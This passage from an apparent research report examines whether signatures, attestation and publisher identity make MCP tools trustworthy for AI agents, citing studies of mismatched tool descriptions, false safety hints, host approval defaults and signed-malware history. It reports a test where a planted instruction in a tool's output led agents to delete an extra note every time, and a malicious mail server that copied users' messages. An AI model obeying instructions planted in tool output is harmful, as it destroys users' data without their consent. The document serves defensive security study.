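The researchers also tried the method with an agent working on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with altered versions. Fifteen tasks received at least one wrong value without the check, and nine did with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes the stored probes could not reveal. One of them worked on data from earlier calls, but the probes referred to data that had never been created. The agent's measured success rate was perfect in every condition, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the wrong values.

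The method compares only replies, so a version of `search_notes` that returned the right passages and also copied them to an advertiser would pass. It is also an unsafe way to find out whether a remote tool is read-only, because each probe is a real call and may do damage if the read-only hint is false. Chen and colleagues therefore limit probes to read-only or sandboxed calls.

### Proving which code runs on a distant machine

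Coldharbour's report covers a package on the user's disk. For Larkfield's hosted service, the host would also need evidence that the code answering its calls is the code that was tested. Remote attestation is meant to provide that evidence.

In a common form, the server contains a security chip with its own private key. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it and adds the hash to the chip's registers, which software can extend but not freely overwrite. The party that wants evidence sends a nonce so that the server can't reuse an old answer. The chip signs the nonce and the register values, and a verifier compares those values with the ones that known software would produce. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker.

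If the values match the code Coldharbour tested, its test result also applies to the hosted service. But the attestation shows only which code is running, so someone still has to check whether that code is harmless.

ACLE-MCP applies the idea to individual calls. The host assigns each call a risk class and sets bounds on it, such as which tool may act on which object. For risky calls, a verifier checks the program on the provider's machine. A separate service then issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, which names that program and those bounds. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. Low-risk reads may skip these steps, so a host that considered `search_notes` harmless might never ask for the evidence.

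The complete system blocked all 190 attack attempts in one set of tests. Without the appraisal and the link to a particular program, it missed 30, in which an attacker had compromised or replaced the program. When the system accepted appraisals up to 50 milliseconds old, it stopped every attack that exploited the gap between check and call. With a limit of half a second it stopped 60%, and with a limit of five seconds it stopped none. The exact thresholds probably depend on the delays built into the attacks, but the results show why one check at connection time is not enough.

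A second test covered six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool. It provides less evidence about attestation because a system without any attestation blocked five of the six by checking the requests. The complete system blocked all six and raised the 95th-percentile delay from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. The main tests only simulated the hardware evidence, so the delay on real hardware is unknown.

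ACLE-MCP also depends on the gate being trustworthy, and the provider or its platform controls the gate. The guarantee fails if requests can reach the tool without passing through the gate. A dishonest Larkfield could build a way around it, so the design protects customers better against an intruder on Larkfield's servers than against Larkfield itself.

### What a clean result leaves open

Harmful code can stay dormant during a test. *MalSkillBench* (2026) ran each of its malicious skills in a sandbox, with a request that suited the skill's advertised purpose, and checked whether the expected attack appeared. Sometimes it didn't, for example because the agent never used the skill or the script crashed. Coldharbour wouldn't know which attack to look for, and might conclude that such a skill was safe. The short trial run by Aun and colleagues also missed nearly half of their malicious releases.

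More test calls help detect only faults that occur at random. If `search_notes` altered a note in a random fraction *p* of searches, the probability of 500 clean searches would be (1 − *p*)^500. That is about 5% for *p* = 0.6%, so Coldharbour could reasonably rule out higher rates. But a malicious author can make the tool alter notes only from September, or only when one customer's name appears, and then 500 clean searches in July are no evidence that the tool is safe.

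A result also holds for only one version, and a version number doesn't identify that version precisely enough. Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 real tools on 16 servers, whose versions they had fixed. Seven tools changed their replies. Three reported the weather, so changes were expected. Three others changed after the same versions were reinstalled, because a software kit they used accepted a wide range of versions of another library. The researchers found no sign of malice. But if Coldharbour hashed only Larkfield's package, its report could still match after a library the package depends on had changed. The subject should therefore list the installed libraries too.

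If a new release, say version 1.1.1, fixes a security hole, users must either keep the tested version with the hole or install the repaired one, which nobody has tested.

The tester needs a reputation as well. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a system that relies on independent checking must also trust the verifiers and tests. The in-toto format does not stop Larkfield from testing its own tool or setting up a friendly laboratory to do so. Still, a host can examine a few testers more easily than thousands of publishers, and a tester with many clients has more to lose from one false report.

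Someone has to pay for the tests, and every option has a drawback. A publisher that pays can look for the most lenient tester. A directory has a reputation to protect, but testing every release of every tool would be expensive, and Anthropic's staff test only selected connectors. Users and host makers benefit most, but a published report helps everyone with the same package, so each has a reason to let others pay. Popular tools will probably be tested first, leaving obscure tools with only their publishers' hints, and those publishers have the least reputation to lose.

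## How often declarations are wrong, and who acts on them

If nobody has tested a tool, a host has only the publisher's description of it, and a signature shows whose description it is. How useful that is depends on how often publishers describe their tools wrongly by mistake, and on whether any host acts differently because of the description.

### Descriptions checked against code

A group at Fudan University in China has measured how often descriptions are wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and compared each tool's name, input format and description with its code. They call a tool inconsistent if

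```
(F_claimed ≠ F_actual)   or   (E_actual ⊈ E_claimed)
```

where F is what the tool does for its caller and E is the set of its other effects on the world. The second condition works in one direction only. A publisher may mention an effect that the tool never has, but may not leave one out.

If Larkfield wrote that `search_notes` also covers attachments, but the code searched only the notes, the tool would fail the first condition. If the search worked as described but also sent each query to an analytics service that the description didn't mention, the tool would fail the second.

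Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description, leaving 17,030 to audit. The researchers' software flagged 1,907 of these as inconsistent, which is 11.20% of the audited tools and 9.93% of all tools. They came from 775 servers, 35.00% of the total. In about three quarters of the cases, the description misstated the tool's function, most often because the publisher claimed something the code did not do. The other 24.8% had undeclared side effects.

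In one example, a developer described a PDF converter as working locally, but the code uploads the file to an outside service. Another developer wrote that a trading tool would wait for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but the code submits it immediately. A tool that should only echo a message also returns a secret key from the server's settings.

If the publishers had signed all 1,907 definitions, every signature would have verified, because the errors were in the authors' own text.

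Shi and colleagues do not try to separate lies from mistakes, but they point out that descriptions become wrong in ordinary development when the code changes and nobody updates the text. Other counts also suggest that plain inaccuracy is common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong explanations of input parameters in 3,449 of 10,831 servers, about 32%. By contrast, Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six catalogues, and their screening tool flagged 18 for suspicious descriptions, though it may have missed carefully written lies.

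### How far to trust the detector

The Fudan detector analyzes a tool's code without running it. It finds where a server registers the tool, takes the description from there, and follows the tool's function into the other functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It records sensitive operations in that code, such as network requests and file deletions, then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

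Models tend to go along with the way a question is put, so the detector uses two opposite prompts. One has the model check that the description and code agree, and the other has it look for a mismatch. If the answers differ, a third prompt gives the model both lines of reasoning and has it decide. The researchers compared the results with their own verdicts on 400 tools. Precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flagged.

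| Prompting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Check for agreement only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Look for a mismatch only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with a ruling on disagreements | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The precision figure should hold for the whole collection, but the recall figure probably does not. The team sampled 200 tools that the detector had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms in the first group and five misses in the second. In the full collection, the detector passed 15,123 tools, about eight times as many as it flagged. If it missed 5 in every 200 of those, it overlooked about 380 inconsistent tools. Its recall would then be about 83%, and the true rate of inconsistency about 13% of audited tools. Five misses are too few for a firm estimate, and the number overlooked could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

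The people who built the detector also made the 400 verdicts. Two of them judged independently, and a third decided where they disagreed. Automated checkers can do much worse when outsiders test them. *Rethinking MCP Security* tested eight popular security scanners for MCP servers and found an average precision of 45.53%. Those scanners do a different job, looking for security risks, but the result is a reason to want an outside check of the Fudan detector too.

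Its results concern descriptions, not safety hints, so they do not easily give an error rate for hints. A tool that searches fewer places than its publisher promised may still have an accurate read-only hint. Undeclared side effects, found in about 470 tools (2.8% of those audited), are more relevant to hints. But these include heavy disk use and data leaks, which may not contradict a read-only hint, and a publisher who left a side effect out of the description may still have set the hint correctly.

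### What publishers declare

Many tools have no hints, so they make no declarations that could be wrong. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, which contained 18,688 distinct servers. They requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 with a remote address, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

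The share of tools with at least one hint is 74.0%, or 52.8% without the publisher Pipeworx. Pipeworx runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, and every one of its tools has all four hints.

The census also gives reason to doubt that publishers have thought about each hint. The most common combination, found on 39.9% of all tools, is read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world. Trofimov and Novikov identify it as Pipeworx's template, and without that publisher the share is 7.3%. If a publisher applies one template to thousands of tools and signs them all, the signatures prove little beyond the fact that the template is the publisher's.

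Hints are less common in smaller samples. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the registry's npm packages, which users run on their own machines. Only 195 started, and 41.2% of their 2,766 tools had hints. Publishers seem to decide about hints for a whole server, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had none. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 of 1,856 tools had annotations. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations are the most common problem with submissions to the company's directory and account for 30% of rejections.

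In the registry census, publishers declared only 3.1% of tools destructive. Although 65.8% of tools set `destructiveHint`, most of those are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint has meaning on 12.9%. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so they did not test whether the declarations are true. The 3.1% figure could mean that few tools are destructive, or that publishers do not declare many destructive tools as destructive.

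### Which hosts act on a hint

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval prompts, helps to decide between these explanations and also shows what hosts do with the hints they receive. It counts a tool as destructive if any possible call to it could permanently erase or replace data, send a message, transfer money or execute whatever command it is given. The researchers had two language models list every tool in 40 code repositories from the official registry, and counted 319 destructive tools among 1,519, or 21%. They also estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own. Their sample differs from the census and their definition is broad, but the gap between 21% and 3.1% suggests that many destructive tools do not declare the danger.

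A missing hint should do no harm, because the protocol tells hosts to assume the worst. Yao and colleagues therefore had AI coding agents read the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and trace what happens by default when a model calls an ordinary tool. Twenty-five of the hosts are applications, and 16 are software kits for building agents. A second agent from a different vendor traced 20 of the hosts again and reached the same result for each.

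Suppose Larkfield publishes a tool that deletes notes, but its validly signed metadata marks it as read-only and non-destructive. The table shows what these false hints would change by comparing the tool with an identical one without hints, under the defaults that Yao and colleagues found.

| What the host does by default | Hosts | Deletion tool without hints | Deletion tool with false hints |
|---|---|---|---|
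| Asks before ordinary calls | 6, including Gemini CLI and Zed | User decides | User decides |
| Asks unless the tool is marked read-only | VS Code | User decides | Runs without asking |
| Decides from the hints | Codex CLI | User decides | Runs without asking |
| Lets a language model decide | Qwen Code | Model decides | Model decides |
| Has no approval step | 32, including Cline, Goose and all 16 kits | Runs without asking | Runs without asking |

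Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the prompt for a tool marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world, meaning that it deals with no outside systems. VS Code also skips the prompt for servers it runs in a sandbox.

The false hint clearly changes the outcome in only two of the 41 hosts. In six others the user gets a prompt whatever Larkfield claims, and in 32 the user would not have been prompted anyway. These counts weight every host equally, but VS Code has a great many users, so the share of people exposed to a false hint may be far larger than two in 41. Claude also belongs with the hosts that use hints, because Anthropic sets permissions for tools in its directory partly based on them.

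An accurate hint also has no effect if the host ignores it. Yao and colleagues built a test server that deletes notes and connected it to agents made with four of the software kits and five inexpensive models. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one. The list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note, about tax records. On a version of the server that had an annotation but no other safeguard, the models attempted the second deletion 180 times and succeeded every time. Signing the annotation would not have prevented any of these deletions, because the kits had no approval step that could take it into account.

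A server can also ask the user for confirmation itself, by sending a question through the host. But Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools don't do this, and most hosts would not pass the question on by default.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) also found that prompts are far from universal, with an approval step in 638 of 1,714 applications that use MCP, or 37.2%. Defaults may also have changed. Li and Gao surveyed four hosts and described all of them as asking before each call by default. One of the four was Cline, which has no approval step in the later study. Commercial products appear to be more careful. Yao and colleagues measured how often an application can run a destructive tool without requiring a human decision. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, the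 share of such combinations of application and tool fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. For these seven they relied on the products' documentation, which is weaker evidence than source code.

### If hosts followed the defaults

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host followed the protocol's pessimistic assumption and asked for approval before each call unless the tool declared itself read-only or non-destructive. For the 25 applications, the share of combinations without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%.

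The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose publishers declared them safe and whose servers do not ask the user either. Since each host's own default no longer matters under this rule, the figure is in effect the share of destructive tools with a falsely reassuring hint, and it is the closest these studies come to testing hints against code. It applies to the tools that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive. The program had missed most destructive tools, and when the researchers included those, the share rose to at least 10.6%.

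These percentages make the hints look more reliable than they are, because most destructive tools have no hint and so cannot have a false one. A better comparison is between false hints and the warnings publishers gave. About 20% of destructive tools have a destructive hint and no confirmation step, and roughly another 10% have a confirmation step and may also have the hint. On these central estimates, publishers deny the danger of about one destructive tool for every two or three whose danger they acknowledge. The ratio is rough, since the 95% interval around the 20% runs from 6.1% to 44%.

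Some of these denials may be true, however. Yao and colleagues count a tool that sends an email or moves money as destructive, but `destructiveHint: false` claims only that a tool adds things and does not delete or overwrite them, so the publisher of an email tool could set it in good faith. Marking the same tool read-only would be much harder to defend, and the published total does not separate the two hints. Two human annotators also judged that some actions the language models had labelled destructive, such as renaming a project, were reversible or harmless. Removing these would shrink the destructive group by about 12%. Measuring the error rate for `readOnlyHint` would require counting that hint alone and checking it against the protocol's definition.

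False hints change little in most open-source hosts today, because those hosts ignore hints. By the same calculation, false hints would matter more if all these hosts adopted the pessimistic rule. A reassuring hint would then be the main way for a destructive call to avoid a prompt, so a publisher's mistake would remove a safeguard that still worked for other publishers' tools.

The rule would also annoy people. In the applications, the share of cases in which the user gets a prompt for a harmless tool that the program had flagged would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Publishers would have a strong reason to mark their tools as safe, and some would do so carelessly. Yao and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which only `readOnlyHint` lets a tool skip the prompt. It would catch tools that wrongly claim to be non-destructive, but it would prompt users even more often.

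### Whether identified publishers make fewer mistakes

A host should believe signed declarations more than unsigned ones only if publishers with a verified identity make fewer mistakes than others. Neither the Fudan study nor the approval study compares the two groups.

Studies disagree on whether a server's popularity is a useful guide. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier comparison of descriptions with code, found systematic differences between popular and obscure servers and between marketplaces. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, concludes that popularity, freshness and licensing give users almost no information. Afsar found that 58.5% of tools in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers had hints, against 41.2% in the random sample. Better-known publishers may therefore take more care with hints, but Afsar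 compared only how often hints were present, not whether they were correct. A publisher's popularity also doesn't show whether anyone has verified its identity, and little-known publishers can have valid certificates.

The evidence shows that checking a publisher's identity doesn't prevent mistakes. Yao and colleagues took their tools from the official registry, where publishers must prove control of the account or web address behind the name they use, and still found destructive tools declared safe. Stricter checks don't rule out errors either. The developer in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* had a verified name on file when OpenAI rejected the app over its hints. The developer suspected the cause was a tool declared read-only that created a session on the developer's own servers. Nobody involved seems to have been lying, and the error came to light because a reviewer compared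 the hint with what the tool did.

One result from Fudan gives some support to the case for knowing a tool's publisher. In that study, 183 servers, 8.27% of the total, accounted for 60.30% of the inconsistencies. Some of this must come from size, because a server with many tools has more chances for error. But servers with several inconsistent tools also tended to repeat the same type of mistake, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared habits and templates. If carelessness is a habit, a publisher's past errors help predict future ones. A signing key would let a host link a new tool to its publisher's past errors, provided that someone checks the tools and publishes the errors.

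Researchers could make the missing comparison by taking tools from a directory that verifies legal identities and from one that checks only names, then testing each `readOnlyHint` against the code or in a sandbox. They would need about 430 annotated tools in each group to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 5% at the usual statistical thresholds, if errors were independent. In practice they would need more, because errors cluster by server. They would also have to separate the effect of the identity check from that of any review, since a directory such as OpenAI's does both.

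## Whether verified identity keeps harmful publishers out

An identity check that doesn't prevent careless errors might still keep out people who mean harm. MCP is too new to have much of a record on this, but Windows programs have carried publishers' signatures since 1996, and researchers have studied harmful signed programs for years. Some people who write harmful programs sign them under their own names, and others use names they have bought or invented. In other cases, an intruder signs with an honest publisher's key or build system. An identity check should catch false names, but it gives no reason to reject a program signed under a genuine one.

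### Exploder

When Microsoft and the certificate authority VeriSign launched Authenticode, Microsoft (1996) said that the checks on developers would eliminate any worry that somebody could pose as one of them.

Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, signed a disruptive ActiveX control called Exploder under his own identity. According to Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), he posted it on his website on 17 June 1996 and had signed it with a personal certificate from VeriSign by 23 August. The control waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers that allowed it, switched off the power. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* reports McLain's claim that he held back, since the control could have reformatted the user's disk. He wanted to show that people should avoid ActiveX altogether.

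Every check worked as designed. Microsoft replied that users who encountered Exploder had "irrefutable proof of the publisher's identity" and so knew whom to hold accountable.

Microsoft and VeriSign also accused McLain of breaking the pledge that every signer had made. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked his certificate, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission. Supporters of ActiveX said the system had worked, because a named individual had signed a hostile program and lost his certificate for it. Opponents answered that an author with worse intentions could have planted a virus and kept quiet about it.

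The opponents have the stronger argument here, but McLain's case doesn't settle how well verified identity deters harmful publishers. He wanted people to know who he was, and losing a personal certificate mattered little next to the publicity, so accountability was unlikely to restrain him. Most people who write harmful software would rather stay anonymous, so identity checks put more pressure on them.

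### A mail tool that copied the mail

Postmark, an email service for businesses, keeps an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send email. In September 2025 somebody published a copy of that server on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on every outgoing message, sending copies of users' invoices, password resets and internal memos to the developer's own server.

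According to Koi, the developer was a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. If that is right, users could find out who he was, and that did not stop him. He didn't answer Koi's questions. He deleted the package from npm, but the copies already installed on users' machines kept forwarding mail.

It is less clear how much reputation he stood to lose. Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on every day, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is correct, the 15 good versions were hardly a track record, although a host that counted releases might have treated them as one. The dues Friedman and Resnick describe would have to build up over months of use, because a publisher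 can release many versions quickly. Koi's estimate of the damage is also uncertain. It assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, which gives about 300 organisations.

Neither Koi nor Postmark mentions a signature by the developer. npm's registry signs packages, which shows that the bytes came from npm, regardless of who wrote them. In the sample audit in npm's *Generating provenance statements*, all 1,267 packages have a registry signature, but only 74 have an attestation that links them to their source code.

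If the developer had signed each release with his own key, version 1.0.16 would have verified like the versions before it. Koi reports that nothing else changed, so a pinned hash of the tool definition would presumably also have matched. A pinned hash of the whole package would have kept users on the old version until they agreed to update, but unsuspecting users would probably have agreed. An attestation might have helped a little more, because it would have pointed to the source code, where anyone who read it could have found the extra line.

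Signing could have stopped the package from passing as Postmark's. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. A host that required Postmark's key for a tool called postmark-mcp would have refused the copy from the first version, but one that accepted any valid signature would have let it in if its publisher had signed it. Postmark had not yet published its server on npm, so users who searched there had no genuine package to compare with the copy.

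### Unwanted programs with genuine certificates

Certificate authorities are supposed to prevent impersonation, but they sometimes fail. On 30 and 31 January 2001, VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft, according to ITPro Today's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates* (2001). Microsoft explained that its software trusted particular certificates rather than names, so even users who had already chosen to trust "Microsoft Corporation" would get a warning before anything signed with the new certificates ran. But the warning would show Microsoft's name, so even a careful user might click "yes".

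Much of the abuse came from companies whose software more or less worked but was unwanted, such as programs that show advertisements or install other programs alongside the one the user asked for. Outright impostors were a smaller problem. In *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads*, Edelman (2005) described signed pop-ups that offered such software to visitors of a web page, and argued that VeriSign, which issued almost all of the certificates, could stop them.

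*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) analysed 356,000 harmful or unwanted Windows files from 2006 to early 2015, of which about 142,000 were signed. Between 88% and 95% of the signed files were potentially unwanted programs (PUP), which the paper distinguishes from malware such as trojans, and the rest were malware. Of the signed unwanted programs, 99.8% used a certificate from a recognised authority, compared with 37% of signed malware.

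Kotzias and colleagues conclude that identity checks pose some barrier to malware but do not affect unwanted programs. This is probably because the makers of unwanted programs are real businesses that can show a certificate authority real documents. One of them, OutBrowse, used 40 companies in six countries to get 97 certificates from five authorities. A one-year certificate cost between $60 and $499, so at list prices all 97 would have cost about $6,000 to $48,000, which a business that profits from installations may regard as an ordinary expense.

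The finding is relevant to tool directories. A publisher that sells users' search queries to advertisers resembles OutBrowse much more than it resembles someone who writes trojans. It has a registered company, a working product, and good reason to submit to a check like OpenAI's on the individual or business behind a listing.

Two years later, *Certified Malware*, by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, examined only malware. Its collection contained more than 150,000 samples from a 2014 data set, of which 325 had signatures, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Of those, 189 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. The collection may not have been representative, but validly signed malware seems to have been rare at the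 time. It was also valuable, since antivirus programs often skipped files with signatures.

### A shop for new identities

Malware authors usually can't show a certificate authority their real identity documents, so somebody else has to obtain certificates for them. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) searched 28 forums, several link directories and four general black markets for certificate sellers, without buying anything or contacting anyone, and found four leading vendors. One opened an online shop in August 2017. Over the 104 days that the researchers tracked its stock, the shop obtained a new certificate every two days on average and took in $16,150. An ordinary certificate cost a few hundred dollars, and an Extended Validation certificate, for which the authority checks the publisher more strictly, cost a few thousand.

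Kozák and colleagues then collected 14,221 samples of signed malware and extracted 1,163 certificates. Some samples had a trusted timestamp, which shows when the file was signed. In that group, malware authors had used about 45% of the certificates within a month of issue. A shop that regularly applies for certificates could keep up such a supply of new ones more easily than thieves who steal keys from established publishers. Studies of earlier malware had traced most of the certificates to legitimate publishers whose keys had been stolen, so Kozák and colleagues infer that the trade had shifted to certificates obtained for abuse.

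The evidence for the shift is indirect. Sellers don't advertise serial numbers, and the researchers could tie only five of the 1,163 certificates to the shop by comparing features such as dates. A thief might also steal a certificate soon after it was issued. Still, the shop's stock and the ages of the certificates are hard to explain without a steady trade.

The sellers' advertisements showed that customers were paying to avoid warnings from SmartScreen, the reputation system in Windows 10. SmartScreen warns users about an unknown program, even if its signature is valid, when the certificate is also unknown. The warning disappears once enough people have installed the program without trouble. An Extended Validation certificate starts with a good reputation, so its holder can skip this waiting period.

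Those prices give real values for *R*, the cost of a new identity in the deterrence condition. The 3,000 in the invented example is in the price range of an Extended Validation certificate. With an ordinary certificate at $300, cheating would become profitable for the throwaway publisher after about seven hours instead of three days.

### The largest count so far

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest measurement and far larger than the earlier ones. It covers 3,216,113 signed harmful Windows files, with samples up to 2024, and 43,286 certificates. The signature was invalid in about 40% of the files, often because the file's author had copied it from another program, and Windows would warn the user. Almost all the remaining abuse involved certificates that recognised authorities had issued, so Windows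 would tell the user that the developer was verified. Zhao and colleagues tried to establish how the abusers had got these certificates.

| How the abuser got a recognised certificate | Certificates | Harmful files signed |
|---|---|---|
| Took a legitimate publisher's key | 284 | 21,991 |
| Used the identity of a real person or company | 193 | 3,070 |
| Invented an identity | 125 | 1,480 |
| Unknown | 22,650 | 1,887,730 |

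Misused or invented identities account for 318 of the 602 cases with an answer, so key theft and abuse of the identity check look about equally common. That comparison is fragile because the last row holds 97% of the certificates. The method also starts from the reasons authorities publish when they revoke a certificate, which favours cases they had already investigated.

In the table, each stolen key signed about 77 harmful files on average, compared with about 14 for each false identity. An established company's certificate may attract less suspicion and so last longer, but the difference could also be an accident of which cases the researchers managed to classify.

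The older result about unwanted programs still holds, as they make up 88% of the harmful files signed with recognised certificates. Abusers also work around bans on a name. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 clusters of certificates in which the same party had registered repeatedly, under one name or slight variations of it, and they describe applicants who chose authorities in countries with lax checks. If a directory banned "Larkfield Ltd", the same publisher could apply again as "Larkfield Limited".

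### A maintainer who earned the trust first

Someone can also build a real reputation under a false identity. XZ Utils is a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 published releases that contained a hidden backdoor. Aun and colleagues note that the maintainer's signature on them was genuine. An engineer found the backdoor after noticing that logins on his machine had become slightly slow. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

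A host that pinned the maintainer's key or checked how long the publisher had been active would have accepted the backdoor. A host that weighed reputation would have had even more reason to accept it. Jia Tan's two years of work built a valuable reputation, which means a high *V* in the deterrence condition. But a reputation restrains only a publisher who plans to keep it, and whoever was behind Jia Tan seems to have wanted the reputation only to use it once.

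Few people will spend two years on one package, so this kind of attack matters mainly for tools with access to something a government or large criminal group would want.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Kozák and colleagues note that the Stuxnet worm carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. To make key theft harder, npm and PyPI now support signing without a long-lived key. The build service confirms which project it is building, a certificate authority called Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate, and the project can discard the private key after signing. A public log records the signature. This leaves no key file to steal, but whoever controls the build while it runs can sign as the project. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a valid signature as "proof of access to that identity while the package was built".

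Attackers got such access twice in the spring of 2026. On 11 May they compromised 84 releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of widely used web-programming libraries (SLSA, 2026). Because they ran their own code inside TanStack's automated build, the releases had valid attestations naming the right repository, build procedure and branch. The malicious code spread itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Nobody could have distinguished these attestations from legitimate ones, and they were accurate in a narrow sense, because TanStack's build system had produced the packages.

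On 1 June an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to publish at least 32 malicious packages under one of the company's npm names. The packages passed every trust control in the path. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, puts their combined downloads at roughly 80,000 a week and says that the packages, too, had valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* adds that the attacker worked from short-lived side branches and never touched the protected main branch.

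The registries had warned their users. npm's documentation says that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code", but that it links to the source so developers can audit it and decide for themselves. PyPI says that an attestation shows "where a PyPI package came from, but not whether you should trust it".

Stricter checks could have caught one attack or the other. The table applies four of them to the published accounts. The results for Red Hat's branch and review are inferences from how the attacker worked.

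| Check | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attestation from the expected repository | Passes | Passes |
| Attestation names the branch used for releases | Passes | Should fail |
| Evidence that somebody reviewed the source change | Passes, since the attackers didn't need to alter the source | Should fail |
| Independent rebuild from the same source gives the same package | Fails | Passes, if the rebuild starts from the attacker's change |

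The SLSA project, whose framework grades build systems by level, argues that a Level 3 build service would have blocked the TanStack attack. Level 2, which npm's provenance reaches, requires a hosted build and a signed record of it. Level 3 also requires that builds can't interfere with one another or access the signing identity. The reasoning is sound for TanStack, though the project is assessing its own framework. Level 3 would have helped much less at Red Hat, where the attacker could decide what the system built.

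SLSA also notes that both TanStack build runs that released malicious packages ended with the status "failed". A simpler check, an alarm on any release from a failed run, would have exposed the attack quickly.

### The thief's loss and the publisher's

Under the deterrence condition, the loss from a theft falls on the publisher, not the thief. TanStack and Red Hat had to answer for the malicious releases, and their users also suffered losses. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the TanStack attack reached it on 11 May. It gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for an investigation that began on 1 June, and Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users. Grafana's own security teams spent the following weeks investigating and strengthening their systems.

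Stricter identity checks would not have stopped the attackers who used stolen keys, and might push others toward stolen keys by making a false identity more expensive. Kozák and colleagues describe a shift from stolen keys to purchased certificates, which suggests that attackers switch to whichever becomes easier. They would presumably return to stolen keys if certificates became harder to buy.

Removing Larkfield from a directory for a release that a thief signed still does some good, because it gives Larkfield and its competitors a reason to guard their build systems better. But it rewards publishers for protecting their keys rather than for giving honest hints, and it hurts small publishers most, because they can least afford a security team. It also gives publishers a reason to conceal a theft for as long as possible.

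### What counts of malware leave out

All of these studies begin with programs that somebody has already recognised as harmful. They can say what share of harmful programs had signatures. A host needs to know something else, namely how much less likely a tool is to be harmful if it has one. The two are connected by a rule of probability:

```
odds(harmful, given signed)
    = odds(harmful) × (share of harmful programs that are signed)
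                      / (share of harmless programs that are signed)
```

A count of signed harmful files, even one as high as three million, doesn't show whether a signature is evidence of safety. That depends on how common signatures are among harmful and harmless programs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a third of harmless programs had valid signatures. In the collection that Kim and colleagues studied, 189 of about 150,000 malware samples (0.13%) did, so a valid signature would have cut the odds that a program was malware by a factor of more than 250. In the collection that Kotzias and colleagues studied, which includes unwanted programs, about 40% of the files had signatures, so a signature would have slightly raised the odds that a program was harmful. Signatures could therefore be strong evidence against some kinds of harmful program and no evidence against others.

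The counts also leave out people who considered writing a malicious tool but were put off by the cost of a certificate and the risk of leaving a name. The closest thing to a measurement of this deterrent comes from Kotzias and colleagues, who found recognised certificates on 99.8% of signed adware but only 37% of signed malware. Signing has obvious benefits for malware, so if authorities' checks were no obstacle, one would expect the two rates to be similar. The samples also omit signed malware that nobody has caught, which could make the deterrent look stronger than it is.

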